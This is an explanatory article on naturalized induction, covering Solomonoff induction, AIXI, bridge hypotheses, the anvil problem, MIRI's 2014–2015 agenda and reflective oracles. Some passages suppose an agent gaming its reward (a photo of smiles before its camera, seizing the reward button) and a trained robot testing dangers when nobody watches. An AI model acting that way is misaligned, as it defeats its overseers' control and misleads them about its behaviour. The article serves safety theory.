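# Naturalized Induction: How an Agent Can Model a World That Contains It

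## Solomonoff induction, AIXI and the separation of agent from world

Naturalized induction is the problem of how a reasoner should learn about a world that physically contains it. For example, a robot that studies physics has its memory in hardware that can overheat, its predictions are events in the universe it is trying to predict, and that universe is much bigger than the robot. The standard mathematical theory of ideal learning leaves this out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California that works on the theory of AI safety, stated the problem formally in 2014 and 2015, and researchers have since proposed several quite different approaches to it.

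Nearly all of those proposals build on or dispute two idealized models. Solomonoff induction is a model of pure prediction, and AIXI is a model of an agent that both predicts and acts. Neither can run on a real computer, and their inventors never meant them to. They are attempts to describe perfect reasoning with unlimited computing power.

### Solomonoff induction

A predictor sees a sequence of bits one at a time and, before each bit, gives the probability that it will be a 1. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed representing every possible explanation of the sequence as a computer program that prints it. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) based the prior probability of a sequence on the length of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine (an abstract computer that can run any program) print that sequence. Shorter programs, which represent simpler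 explanations, get more weight.

The exact weights come from a thought experiment with a coin. As Solomonoff described it in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (2013), a paper from the 1980s that went online in 2013, someone flips a coin over and over and feeds the results to the machine as its program. The chance that the first flips spell out a particular program *p*, of length $\ell(p)$ bits, is $2^{-\ell(p)}$. So the probability that the machine's output begins with a string *x* is

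$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where *U* is the machine. The sum counts only minimal programs, those that would no longer print *x* if they lost their last bit, so that no run of coin flips enters twice. The probability that a 1 comes after *x* is then $M(x1)/(M(x0)+M(x1))$.

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes the same idea as a procedure. It starts with every program, each weighted by 2 to the power of minus its length. When a bit arrives, the procedure discards each program that printed a different bit or printed nothing. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that print a 1 next.

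Suppose there were only three programs:

| Program's output | Length | Prior weight | Weight after a 0 arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000... | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 0101... | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 111... | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 |

Before any data arrives, the probability of a 1 is (1/8)/(1/2) = 1/4. Then a 0 arrives and rules out the third program. The other two have a total weight of 3/8, and only the second program prints a 1 next, so the probability of a 1 is now (1/8)/(3/8) = 1/3. If a 1 arrives, only the second program is left, and every later prediction is certain.

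The real model has infinitely many programs. Some use the remaining coin flips as a source of randomness, so the hypotheses include both fixed sequences and noisy processes, such as rolls of a biased die.

Solomonoff's main theorem is about how fast the predictions improve. Suppose a process generates the bits at random, according to probabilities that a program of *b* bits can compute. If we square the difference between the true and predicted probabilities of a 1 at each step, the expected sum of these squares over the whole sequence is less than $\tfrac{1}{2}\,b\ln 2$. For a 100-bit source, this is about 35, however long the sequence is, so the predicted probability can be off by 0.5 or more at no more than about 139 steps on average. Solomonoff points out in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* that the error per bit must therefore shrink faster than 1/*n*. The bound holds because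 the true source is one of the hypotheses, with a weight of about $2^{-b}$, so the mixture of all hypotheses always gives the data at least $2^{-b}$ times the probability that the true source gives them.

Some programs print *x* and then compute forever without printing anything more. Their weight goes to neither $x0$ nor $x1$, so $M(x0)+M(x1)$ is less than $M(x)$. This shortfall makes *M* a *semimeasure*, and the division in the prediction rule corrects for it. No program can compute *M* exactly, because *M* learns every computable sequence and no computable predictor can do that. For any computable predictor, a program can print a sequence whose next bit is always the one the predictor considers less likely, and the predictor never learns that sequence.

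### AIXI

In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended the model from prediction to action. At each step *t*, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a *percept* $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. The agent tries to maximize its total reward. A hypothesis is now a program *q* that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts. Its weight is still $2^{-\ell(q)}$.

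Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write AIXI's choice at step *k*, with a horizon at step *m*, in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum is the total weight of the programs that would produce a given history of percepts in response to a given series of actions. The square brackets contain the total reward in that history from now until the horizon. The alternating sums and maxima work backwards through time. The sums average over what the environment might send, and the maxima select the best action available at each of the agent's turns. AIXI performs the first action of the best plan, receives a percept, and calculates again. Another version has no fixed horizon and gives less weight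 to later rewards so that the total stays finite.

A small example shows what the alternation does. Suppose two programs are consistent with the data. One has weight 1/4 and gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent presses the left button; the other has weight 1/8 and gives 1 whenever it presses the right. Two steps remain. If the agent presses left first, it learns which world it is in and can press the correct button on the second step. Its expected reward is 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3. Starting with right gives 4/3, and so does a fixed plan to press left twice. AIXI therefore presses left, and because part of the value of that press is the information it provides, the formula produces exploration without a separate rule.

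Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same ingredients into a way to grade any agent. They began from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu\in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, the rule that maps a history to an action. *E* is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for the environment $\mu$, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. The Legg-Hutter score is thus an average of the agent's performance over all these environments, weighted toward simpler ones. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does nothing useful outside chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many.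 AIXI has the highest possible score, more or less by construction, because Legg and Hutter derived the score from AIXI's equations.

### The Cartesian boundary

Both models assume that the agent and the world are separate and interact only through fixed channels. This separation is called the *Cartesian boundary*, after Descartes's division of mind from matter. Soares pictures Solomonoff's predictor as looking at the world through a small slit that lets sense data in, and Hutter as adding a second slit that lets actions out.

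The usual comparison is with a person playing a video game. Demski and Garrabrant call their player Alexei. He sees the game only on a screen and affects it only through a controller, and he can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He does not have to think about himself, because he is not in the game, and nothing that happens in it can damage his brain or change how he makes decisions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) makes the last point about AIXI: its actions respond to what it perceives, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its fixed policy.

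The boundary between agent and world is part of the formula's notation, in which the program *q* takes actions as inputs. No hypothesis has to explain where the actions come from, and none can describe a world in which the machinery that computes $a_k$ breaks. If a falling rock were about to crush a real machine running something like AIXI, the formula would still sum over percepts and actions after the impact.

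### Realizability and the grain of truth

Solomonoff's convergence theorem requires that the true source of the data be among the hypotheses. This condition is called *realizability*, and it means that the prior gives the true world a probability above zero. When the world contains other agents, the prior must also give positive probability to their true behavior, a condition game theorists call a *grain of truth*. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) states that if the learner's mixture contains the true combination of policy and environment with positive weight, then with probability 1 its forecasts of the whole future converge to the true probabilities. This holds even if the world is not stable or repetitive.

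Realizability is an optimistic assumption in most statistical work, and with several agents it can be hard to satisfy at all. Suppose two players each start with a list of policies the other might follow, and each works out the best response to that list. That response may be on neither list. Adding it to the opponent's list changes the opponent's beliefs and therefore the opponent's best response, possibly to a policy the first player had not listed. From the start, the lists have to include the players' best responses to those same lists.

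Some guarantees hold without the condition. Demski and Garrabrant describe a Bayesian learner as someone who divides trust among experts. Over any stretch of data, the learner's total logarithmic loss (the penalty for giving low probability to what happened) exceeds that of an expert with prior weight *w* by at most $\log(1/w)$. For an expert with a weight of 1/8, the gap is never more than 3 bits, even if every expert is wrong about the world. They therefore warn against the common remark that AIXI "assumes the world is computable", since AIXI predicts almost as well as any computable predictor in any world.

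When no hypothesis is true, this bound is the learner's only guarantee. Its beliefs can still swing back and forth forever, its probabilities can be badly calibrated, and its estimates of hidden causes can be worthless. The bound also covers only predictions. Demski and Garrabrant know of two optimality results for AIXI's actions, and both assume realizability. One is nearly true by definition, and the other applies to a variant that randomizes somewhat.

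### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

AIXI's hypotheses about the world are the *lower semicomputable* environments. A quantity is lower semicomputable if some program can print a series of estimates that never decrease and that approach the true value, although an observer can't tell how far the latest estimate is from that value. Solomonoff's *M* is the standard example. A program can approximate $M(x)$ by running all programs in parallel and adding each one's weight to a total when it turns out to print *x*. The total never decreases, and its limit is $M(x)$. The class of lower semicomputable environments includes every computable environment, as well as AIXI's own predictive mixture, which is the weighted sum of all its hypotheses.

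It does not include AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove first that no program can compute AIXI's choices, by a relative of the argument that ruled out a computable version of *M*:

1. Suppose a program could compute them. Then another program could serve as a hostile environment that runs the first one to find out what AIXI will do next. It pays nothing as long as the agent does exactly that, and it pays full reward forever once the agent does anything else.
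2. This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some prior weight *w* above zero.
3. Put AIXI in it. AIXI always does what AIXI does, so it never earns anything, and its forecasts for its own course of action converge to the truth. The reward it expects from carrying on falls towards zero.
4. The hostile environment has fitted every percept so far, so its weight is still at least *w*. By AIXI's own calculation, a deviation is therefore worth at least *w*.
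5. Sooner or later the value of carrying on is less than *w*. A maximizer would deviate at that point and AIXI, by assumption, does not. The supposition was false.

AIXI's policy is also not lower semicomputable. If it were, some procedure would eventually confirm the chosen action and never confirm any other. Since there are finitely many actions, one could run the procedure on all of them in parallel until it confirmed one. That would compute the policy, which is impossible.

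AIXI faces an extra difficulty when it chooses actions, because it must compare expected rewards, and finite approximations cannot determine whether two of them are exactly equal. Leike and Hutter find that for some universal machines the original infinite-horizon AIXI is not even *limit computable*, a weaker property that requires only a series of guesses that converges to the right answer, whether the guesses rise or fall along the way. They also construct a limit-computable version that comes within any chosen margin of the best possible reward. Meulemans and colleagues note that this version is still not lower semicomputable, so it too lies outside the class.

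None of this is a problem for AIXI when it interacts with an ordinary computable world from the outside, because its hypotheses take its actions as inputs and don't have to predict them. Problems arise when AIXI is part of what must be predicted. A world that contains a second AIXI is not lower semicomputable, so the first one gives it no prior weight, and the convergence theorem no longer applies. The same happens if actions are no longer treated as inputs and a Solomonoff-style predictor has to predict AIXI's own actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call this situation unrealizable because a process outside the hypothesis class generates the history. Since 2015, one line of work has addressed this by using a special kind of oracle to enlarge the class until it includes the agent.

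Limiting the predictor to finite computing power does not solve the problem. Soares considers a predictor that looks only at programs shorter than some limit and runs each for at most *t* steps between observations. Because it has to run many such programs, the predictor itself needs more than *t* steps. Any program that simulates a world containing the predictor also needs more than *t* steps, so the predictor does not consider it. The predictor therefore assigns probability zero to its own existence. Raising the limit does not help, because the predictor's own running time rises with it.

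## 2012 to 2015: The problem of an agent inside the world it predicts

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, proposed the first formal measure of intelligence for an agent that exists entirely inside its environment. They objected to earlier measures for two reasons. First, a machine that followed AIXI's definition exactly would compute forever and never act. Second, those measures place the agent outside its environment, which makes it immortal. They warned that a real machine may take very large risks if it does not recognize that something might alter its memory or processor.

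### An agent on the environment's tape

"Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" moves the agent into the environment in two stages. In the *space-embedded* version, the agent's code and memory are part of the environment, but an outside oracle still runs the code and returns the result at once. At each step the agent proposes its next code, and the environment determines the code it actually gets. The environment can read and overwrite the agent's code and memory directly, so separate channels for actions and observations are unnecessary.

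In the *space-time-embedded* version, the oracle disappears as well. The environment runs the agent's code by its own laws, so the agent gets only as much computing time as those laws allow. Orseau and Ring picture the environment as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine uses that tape like any other working memory. The best agent is then

$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

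Here $\pi_t$ is the string of bits on the agent's tape at time *t*, and the initial string $\pi_1$ can be at most $\tilde l$ bits long. The distribution $\rho$ gives the probability of the tape's next contents, given its earlier contents. The function *u* assigns each history a utility between 0 and 1, and the weights $\gamma_t$ sum to 1, so the total is finite.

AIXI's formula takes a maximum at every turn, but this one takes only one, at the start. Once the programmers have written $\pi_1$, the laws of the environment determine everything else. Orseau and Ring accept that only the programmers therefore make a genuine choice, and add that the programmers are part of the environment too.

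Their example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells. Its utility is 1 as long as a particular pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can enter from outside and destroy the heart. The best starting square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, and if the square is large enough, it may have to contain machinery that detects gliders and reacts to them. As the square and its surroundings interact, the boundary between them can blur or disappear.

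An embedded agent that calculates the effects of its actions also changes the world by calculating, which threatens an infinite regress. Orseau and Ring avoid this by evaluating every candidate program from the outside and picking the best. Their formula for doing so requires $\rho$, and they admit that they "greatly lack insight" into it, since it stands for the universe we live in. Soares objected that a formula that takes $\rho$ as given describes the problem of programmers who already have beliefs about the world and want to know which program to install. It does little to explain naturalized induction, the problem of how to arrive at such beliefs, and from what prior.

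MIRI's researchers still thought the framework fit the real world better than the traditional one. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) studied agents that treat their own future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. In a model based on formal logic, they found that a naive design can put off an important task forever, because at every step it concludes that a later version will do it.

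### Bridge hypotheses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had been discussing the learning side of the problem on Facebook, and Rob Bensinger turned those thoughts into a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. Bensinger (2013), in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, began with an imaginary agent named Cai that sees four colored patches at a time and has to predict the next four. Cai assumes that it is the center tile of a 3 × 3 grid, that every tile is black, white or gray, and that the four patches show its four neighbors. Two hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen:

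| | How tiles look to Cai | How tiles change |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow, gray looks magenta | Neighboring gray and white tiles swap shades, with an exception that turns some white tiles black; some black tiles turn white, with a further exception |
| Hypothesis B | The same, except that a gray tile to the north looks cyan | Neighboring gray and white tiles swap shades |

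The middle column contains *bridge hypotheses*, which connect the physical world to the agent's data. Hypothesis A has a simple bridge and complicated physics, and Hypothesis B has the reverse. They differ on the tiles Cai cannot see and the colors that will come next. Cai therefore cannot work out the physics of its world without also working out how that physics produces its experiences.

The prior has to penalize complexity in both the model of the world and the bridges that link it to Cai's experience. If it doesn't penalize complicated bridges, Cai could decide that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each atom to some complex experience. If it penalizes them too heavily, Cai will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own mental states.

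Bridges also connect an agent's experience to its own hardware. An AI that examined itself under a microscope might find transistors with positive and negative voltages, but it would still need a hypothesis about which voltage corresponds to the 1 it registers internally. AIXI has a completely rigid bridge, in which a percept is whatever the environment program prints. Bensinger (2014) calls this a bridge axiom in *The Problem with AIXI*. AIXI can be uncertain about which program is running but not about that link. Programmers could give a real machine a fixed bridge too, but they would be claiming certainty about how its circuits produce its data, and a repair or upgrade could make that claim false.

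*Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (Bensinger, 2014) calls bridge hypotheses "extremely awkward", because nobody knows how to weigh complexity in a bridge against complexity in physics, and because a rule that works for one kind of brain may fail when the agent expands onto new hardware. Bensinger kept them because an agent has both data and expectations, and something has to compare the two. Without a bridge, Cai would collect its colors and never learn from them. The only approach he knew of that might not need them was *updateless decision theory* (UDT), in which an agent chooses a complete plan for responding to every possible input and never updates its hypotheses. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, later argued against bridge rules altogether.

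### The anvil problem

Yudkowsky gave the best-known illustration of what goes wrong without flexible bridges. The wiki entry *Anvil Problem* quotes him as saying that AIXI and its computable relative AIXItl would sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". AIXItl considers only programs up to *l* bits long that run for at most *t* steps per turn.

AIXI expects to perceive, after the anvil lands, whatever the simplest programs consistent with its past would print. Bensinger suggests that a robot that has spent its life in a laboratory would probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. If it has noticed that its camera lens sometimes gets gritty, it might expect a clearer view once the camera is gone. AIXI explores whenever the information seems valuable enough, so it may test this.

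An obvious fix is to include programs that halt, so that the agent can predict that its percepts will stop. Bensinger replies that such programs will always have too little weight. Suppose one program fits the robot's entire history and continues in the same way, and a second is identical except for an instruction to halt when the anvil strikes. If that instruction takes 20 bits, the halting program starts with about one millionth of the other's weight. Both programs predict the same percepts until the anvil strikes, so nothing the robot observes can change that ratio before it is destroyed.

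A special output symbol for death, which can be followed only by itself, has the same difficulty. The programmers could instead delete every hypothesis that predicts reward after a fatal event, but they would have to list in advance every series of camera images that might come just before a death.

The post is a dialogue, and Xia, its fictional defender of AIXI, makes the good point that a Solomonoff predictor can predict endless blank input. After seeing 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, it will readily predict 2 and then zeros forever. Bensinger replies that a robot's percepts before it falls off a cliff are a complicated mixture of good and bad rather than a countdown, and that every bad stretch so far has ended.

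Less drastic changes also cause trouble. AIXI can represent some kinds of damage. If someone crosses the wires to a robot's wheels, AIXI can model this as an environment in which "left" has the effect of "right". But its formula assumes that each future action will come from the same maximization, applied to an accurate record of the past. A corrupted memory or a faster processor would change how the machine chooses, and no hypothesis about the environment can express that. AIXI could learn to predict every reading from a sensor pointed at its own memory chips and still be confident that damage to the chips would leave its memories intact.

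AIXI also cannot learn from the misfortunes of similar machines the way people learn from each other's. Someone who has never taken a hallucinogen can see how it affects other people and infer that it would affect them similarly, because they know their brains are alike. AIXI can model those people very well, but none of its hypotheses identifies AIXI as one of them.

### Soares's three questions

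Soares's report, which MIRI's *New report* announced in January 2015 as the fifth of six on its research agenda, tried to say what a formal version of the problem would look like. His model was the problem that Solomonoff induction solves, which he wrote as a score for any predictor *A*:

$$SI(A)=\sum_{M\in T}2^{-\langle M\rangle}S_M(A),\qquad S_M(A)=\sum_t\big[M_t\log A_t+(1-M_t)\log(1-A_t)\big]$$

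*T* is the set of all Turing machines, $\langle M\rangle$ is the length of machine *M* in bits, $M_t$ is the bit *M* prints at step *t*, and $A_t$ is the probability the predictor assigned to that bit being 1. With logarithms to base 2, a perfect predictor scores 0 against a machine, and one that always assigns probability 1/2 loses one point per step. The definition combines a set of environments, a way of scoring the predictor in each, and a weighting of the environments by simplicity. Soares wanted the same three components for a predictor inside its environment, and each raised an open question.

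*Which environments should count?* Almost no Turing machines contain a given algorithm, so it would be strange to test it against all of them. Testing it only against machines that do contain it requires a definition of "contain", and Soares reports that intuitions about this have been hard to formalize. The set of test environments must also include the real world. The Standard Model of particle physics seems to be computable to any finite precision, but physicists once thought the world was Newtonian, and an AI meant to be a better scientist than its programmers should not have to assume that their physics is correct.

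An embedded agent is hard to score because it can change what there is to predict. It might build new sensors, or rearrange its surroundings to make them easier to predict. Soares asks whether either should improve its score. Solomonoff's setting doesn't answer this, because his predictor only observes. Scoring is even harder when the environment can alter the agent's internals and the boundary between agent and environment can shift.

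The agent's prior should favor simple worlds, but a simplicity measure over "possible realities" is hard to define before anyone knows what the possible realities are. Soares hoped that finding the right prior would also show how a reasoner's own existence should affect its beliefs.

He expected any answers to be uncomputable, as Solomonoff's are, and wanted them as a standard for judging practical programs. An embedded reasoner also faces a problem of size. Solomonoff's predictor can handle any computable environment because it is larger than all of them, but a reasoner inside the world can't be larger than the world. Limiting the hypotheses doesn't help, because running them all takes more computation than any one of them is allowed. A predictor that runs the roughly one million 20-bit programs for 1,000 steps each needs about a billion steps per turn, far more than any of those programs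 gets, so it gives probability zero to every world that contains it. Bayesian updating multiplies the prior, so no evidence can raise that probability above zero.

An embedded agent must reason about worlds that it cannot simulate. In MIRI's technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) compare this to a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A person may know exactly how the machine works and still not know which chute the ball will come out of. They call this kind of uncertainty *logical uncertainty*. Standard probability theory cannot represent it because the theory assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of its hypotheses.

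### The Heating Up game

Soares then considered agents that act. In his Heating Up game, an agent faces a box that holds ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but the agent has to reverse a hash to find X. A hash is a function that is easy to compute but takes a great deal of computation to reverse. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot.

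| | Agent stays cool | Agent overheats |
|---|---|---|
| Action P | 1 | 0 |
| Action X | 10 | 0 |

Hutter's framework cannot describe this game. Two agents might both output X, one after a brute-force search that made it hot and the other by an efficient method that kept it cool. The game should give the hot agent a reward of 0 and the cool agent a reward of 10. But in Hutter's framework the environment is a program that receives only the agent's actions, so it receives the same X from both agents and has to reward them equally. The Legg-Hutter score therefore excludes problems in which the physical side effects of thinking matter.

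Scoring an agent in the Heating Up game requires finding it in the environment and working out what it could have done. This is easy for AIXI, which can run an environment program on any series of actions. But a deterministic agent in a deterministic world will only ever act one way, and Soares had no accepted method for describing the world in which the same agent does something else.

### Ontology identification

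AIXI's goals also refer to the reward it receives, but they need to refer to what happens in the world. Suppose an agent earns reward whenever its video feed shows smiling human faces. If the agent is good enough at maximizing reward, it will put a photograph of smiling people in front of the camera and keep it there. Soares argues that having a human press a reward button would not solve this, because a sufficiently capable agent would keep the human happy while it looked for a way to take over the button.

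Soares illustrates the difficulty with an agent that should make diamonds. Its score is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. This goal is much easier to define than "flourishing humans", but the agent's learned model is a Turing machine that predicts its observations well, and nothing on that machine's tape is labeled "carbon". *Ontology identification* is the task of finding, inside such a model, the things the goal refers to.

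If the model simulates individual atoms, someone might be able to find them in it. If it uses quantum mechanics, atoms are only approximate patterns in it, as water is in a model made of atoms, and in many cases it will be unclear whether a pattern counts as an atom. An agent that keeps learning may also move from an atomic model to a quantum one, and it has to find the carbon again after each such change.

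A reader called benjyhirsch suggested keeping Hutter's setup but choosing a better reward function, one that takes the whole history of observations and actions as its input. Soares agreed that an agent must ultimately base its decisions on what it observes. But a reward function for diamonds would have to infer the state of the outside world from the observations and then count the diamond in it. He replied that writing such a function is most of the work of building a general AI.

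### Why MIRI thought it mattered for safety

In MIRI's agenda, naturalized induction and ontology identification make up "realistic world-models", one of four topics in the design of highly reliable agents. The others are decision theory, logical uncertainty, and how an agent can reason reliably about a successor smarter than itself. The topics depend on each other. For example, Soares and Fallenstein thought formalizing naturalized induction would require a theory of logical uncertainty.

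Soares and Fallenstein justify this research by arguing that testing can't establish the safety of a system smarter than its testers. In a 2002 experiment, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio that picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have revealed this solution. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the designers of a powerful system need to know exactly what problem it is supposed to solve and why they should expect it to succeed.

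Soares and Fallenstein compare the state of the field to chess before computers. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the opponent's moves are not determined by the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution that uses trees of moves and backtracking. It is far too slow to run in full, but practical chess programs are based on it. MIRI wanted a description of that kind for an agent that acts inside the world. They acknowledge that practice has often come before theory, and claim only that some theory should come first where mistakes can kill people.

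MIRI's writers did not fully agree about the danger. According to the agenda, an agent that solves the wrong problem, such as optimizing its observations, may well become superintelligent. Bensinger had argued in March 2014 that an agent with a rigid boundary between itself and the world would not understand self-improvement well enough to become very powerful. He therefore did not consider it a plausible candidate for either a dangerous or a beneficial AI. On that view, any superintelligence would already have overcome the problem. In the comments on *Solomonoff Cartesianism* (Bensinger, 2014), he replied that this would be little comfort, because a dangerous AI's solution might not carry over to a design people could understand.

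### Could experience teach AIXI about its own hardware?

Many readers thought that the problem would disappear with enough data, because AIXI is extremely good at finding patterns and can examine the physical machine that runs it. Bensinger voices this objection through Xia, who proposes a scanner that passes over the machine's transistors and feeds their states into its input. Xia adds that trainers could make harmless changes to the robot, such as putting a magnet on a fuse to slow its right arm, and could punish it a little more with each step toward a cliff. Xia argues that Solomonoff induction generalizes so well that, after learning about eight dangers, it should recognize a ninth.

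Bensinger has three replies:

- The robot learns to predict what its trainers consider dangerous, so it will ignore a threat that it expects them to miss.
- Small punishments near the edge don't rule out a large reward at the bottom, and a good Bayesian might jump to find out.
- The robot will notice that punishments come when a hand moves toward the button, and will test whether the cliff is safe when nobody is watching.

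These replies are about training by reward and don't address what AIXI can learn from observation alone. A commenter called Cyan raised that question in a comment on *Failures of an embodied AIXI* (Soares, 2014). AIXI's hypotheses include detailed simulations of a world containing a robot that behaves almost exactly as AIXI does. If AIXI is running in such a robot, those simulations will predict best and gain weight. They will continue past the robot's destruction, but people can also predict what the world will be like after they die.

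Soares answered that AIXItl might well discover that the contents of its memory chips track its own reasoning. But it would still treat this as a coincidence of sorts, and "wouldn't pay a penny" to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting the code. He thought that Bayesian updating works well and that the fault lies in the prior. He doubted that Solomonoff's prior was the right one to start from.

Cyan then found the boundary in their own example. The simulation includes the robot's circuits, but at each step it takes the robot's next action as an input from outside. If a laser cut the simulated robot in half, the action would still arrive at its output wire. Cyan conceded the point, but later became unsure again after reading Hutter's definition more closely.

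Another reader suggested putting several AIXItl machines in a room with mirrors, letting each read the others' inputs, and dropping an anvil on one. The survivors would see the crushed machine's data turn to garbage and might conclude that anvils are bad for machines like themselves. A reply pointed out that this would be only one more percept for the survivors, since their own input would not have stopped.

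The debate resumed with the 2015 report, when benjyhirsch proposed giving the agent in the Heating Up game a sensor for its own heat. Soares accepted that some agents with high Legg-Hutter scores might then play well, but he thought AIXItl almost certainly would not, because it can't consider computing less for a few steps to cool down. He mainly argued that the score does not measure this ability, so a high score gives no reason to expect it.

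The objection weakens the anvil story. After seeing other machines crushed, or after losing a motor, AIXI could learn that certain events leave its actions without effect and its reward at zero. Any learner also risks a fatal first mistake. One commenter, a parent, remarked that their children would have been maimed or killed long ago without supervision. But no amount of data can teach AIXI that its future choices depend on its hardware, because it never treats those choices as something to explain. Neither side had proved how badly this would affect its behavior.

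### What a solution had to supply

Wei Dai, who invented UDT, thought it might already solve the problem. Mathematical facts have physical consequences. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no computer will ever find a counterexample to it. An agent's decision is also a mathematical fact, about what a certain algorithm outputs. The agent can therefore ask what would follow in every universe it cares about if its algorithm gave a particular output, without needing a special bridge between its experiences and physics.

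Yudkowsky replied that this might settle one aspect of how to write bridge rules. He objected that it did not supply a prior over universes, explain how an agent finds the processes in a universe that compute the same thing it does, or show how to reason with a model much smaller than the world. He also asked how the agent should reinterpret its inputs after someone adds a new sensor. Dai agreed that the prior was an unsolved problem and thought a good theory of logical uncertainty might solve several of the others.

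Together, the agenda, Soares's report and the LessWrong discussions required the following of a theory of naturalized induction:

1. A set of possible worlds that includes the real one, with a definition of what it means for a world to contain the reasoner.
2. A way to score the reasoner that still works when the world can change it and when the boundary between them moves.
3. A prior that favors simpler worlds within that set.
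4. An account of how physical events relate to the reasoner's data, through bridge hypotheses or something that replaces them, which covers damage, upgrades and death.
5. A way to reason about worlds too large for the reasoner to compute, so that it does not give probability zero to its own existence.

For an agent that also pursues goals, they added two more:

6. An account of what would happen if the agent acted differently, including the physical effects of its own computation.
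7. A method for finding the things its goals refer to inside whatever model of the world it learns.

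## 2015 to 2016: Reflective oracles and logical induction

In 2015, MIRI researchers found a way to include an ideal reasoner in its own set of hypotheses. A year later, they showed how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to the results of computations it doesn't have time to run.

### Two programs that read each other's code

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) begins with the game of Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each can read the other's source code. If the first is going to play heads, the second will foresee it and play tails. But the first will foresee that too and play tails instead. No pair of choices is stable. If each program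 tries to predict the other by running it, both loop forever.

A *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that reveals whether any ordinary program will ever stop, does not help, because a machine with such an oracle can't in general predict another machine that has the same one. It can predict only ordinary programs. Classical game theory gets around the difficulty with mixed strategies, such as each player choosing heads with probability 1/2. But it has to list the players separately from the rest of the world, although real players are physical objects like rocks and clouds. Fallenstein and her coauthors wanted a theory in which players are an ordinary part of the environment.

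Benya Fallenstein posted an early model on a forum in *Topological truth predicates* (2014). Paul Christiano replied that he had discussed a version closer to computer science with Scott Aaronson in March 2013.

### An oracle that sometimes flips a coin

Their oracle takes a machine *M* and a probability *p*, and answers 1 or 0. Roughly speaking, the answer 1 means that *M* outputs 1 with probability at least *p*, and the answer 0 means that the probability is at most *p*. The machine can flip coins, and it can also call the same oracle, which makes a version of the liar paradox possible. Let *M* ask about itself and output the opposite of the answer:

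$$M = 1 - O(M,\,0.5)$$

If the oracle always answers 1, *M* always outputs 0, and if it always answers 0, *M* always outputs 1, so either answer is wrong.

The solution is to let the oracle answer at random. If it answers 1 with probability 0.5, *M* outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and both answers are correct.

In general, an oracle is *reflective* if it meets two conditions for every machine *M* and every rational number *p* between 0 and 1:

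$$P(M=1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p)=1 \text{ with certainty}$$

$$P(M=0) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p)=0 \text{ with certainty}$$

If a machine always halts with a 0 or a 1, the second condition applies whenever its probability of outputting 1 is less than *p*. If that probability is exactly *p*, neither condition applies, and the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random. Each call is independent of the others.

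The random answer does not have to be 50/50. Let a machine *N* output the opposite of $O(N, 0.7)$, and try different probabilities for the oracle's answer:

| Chance that the oracle answers 1 | Chance that *N* outputs 1 | Answer the definition requires | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | No |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Any | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | No |

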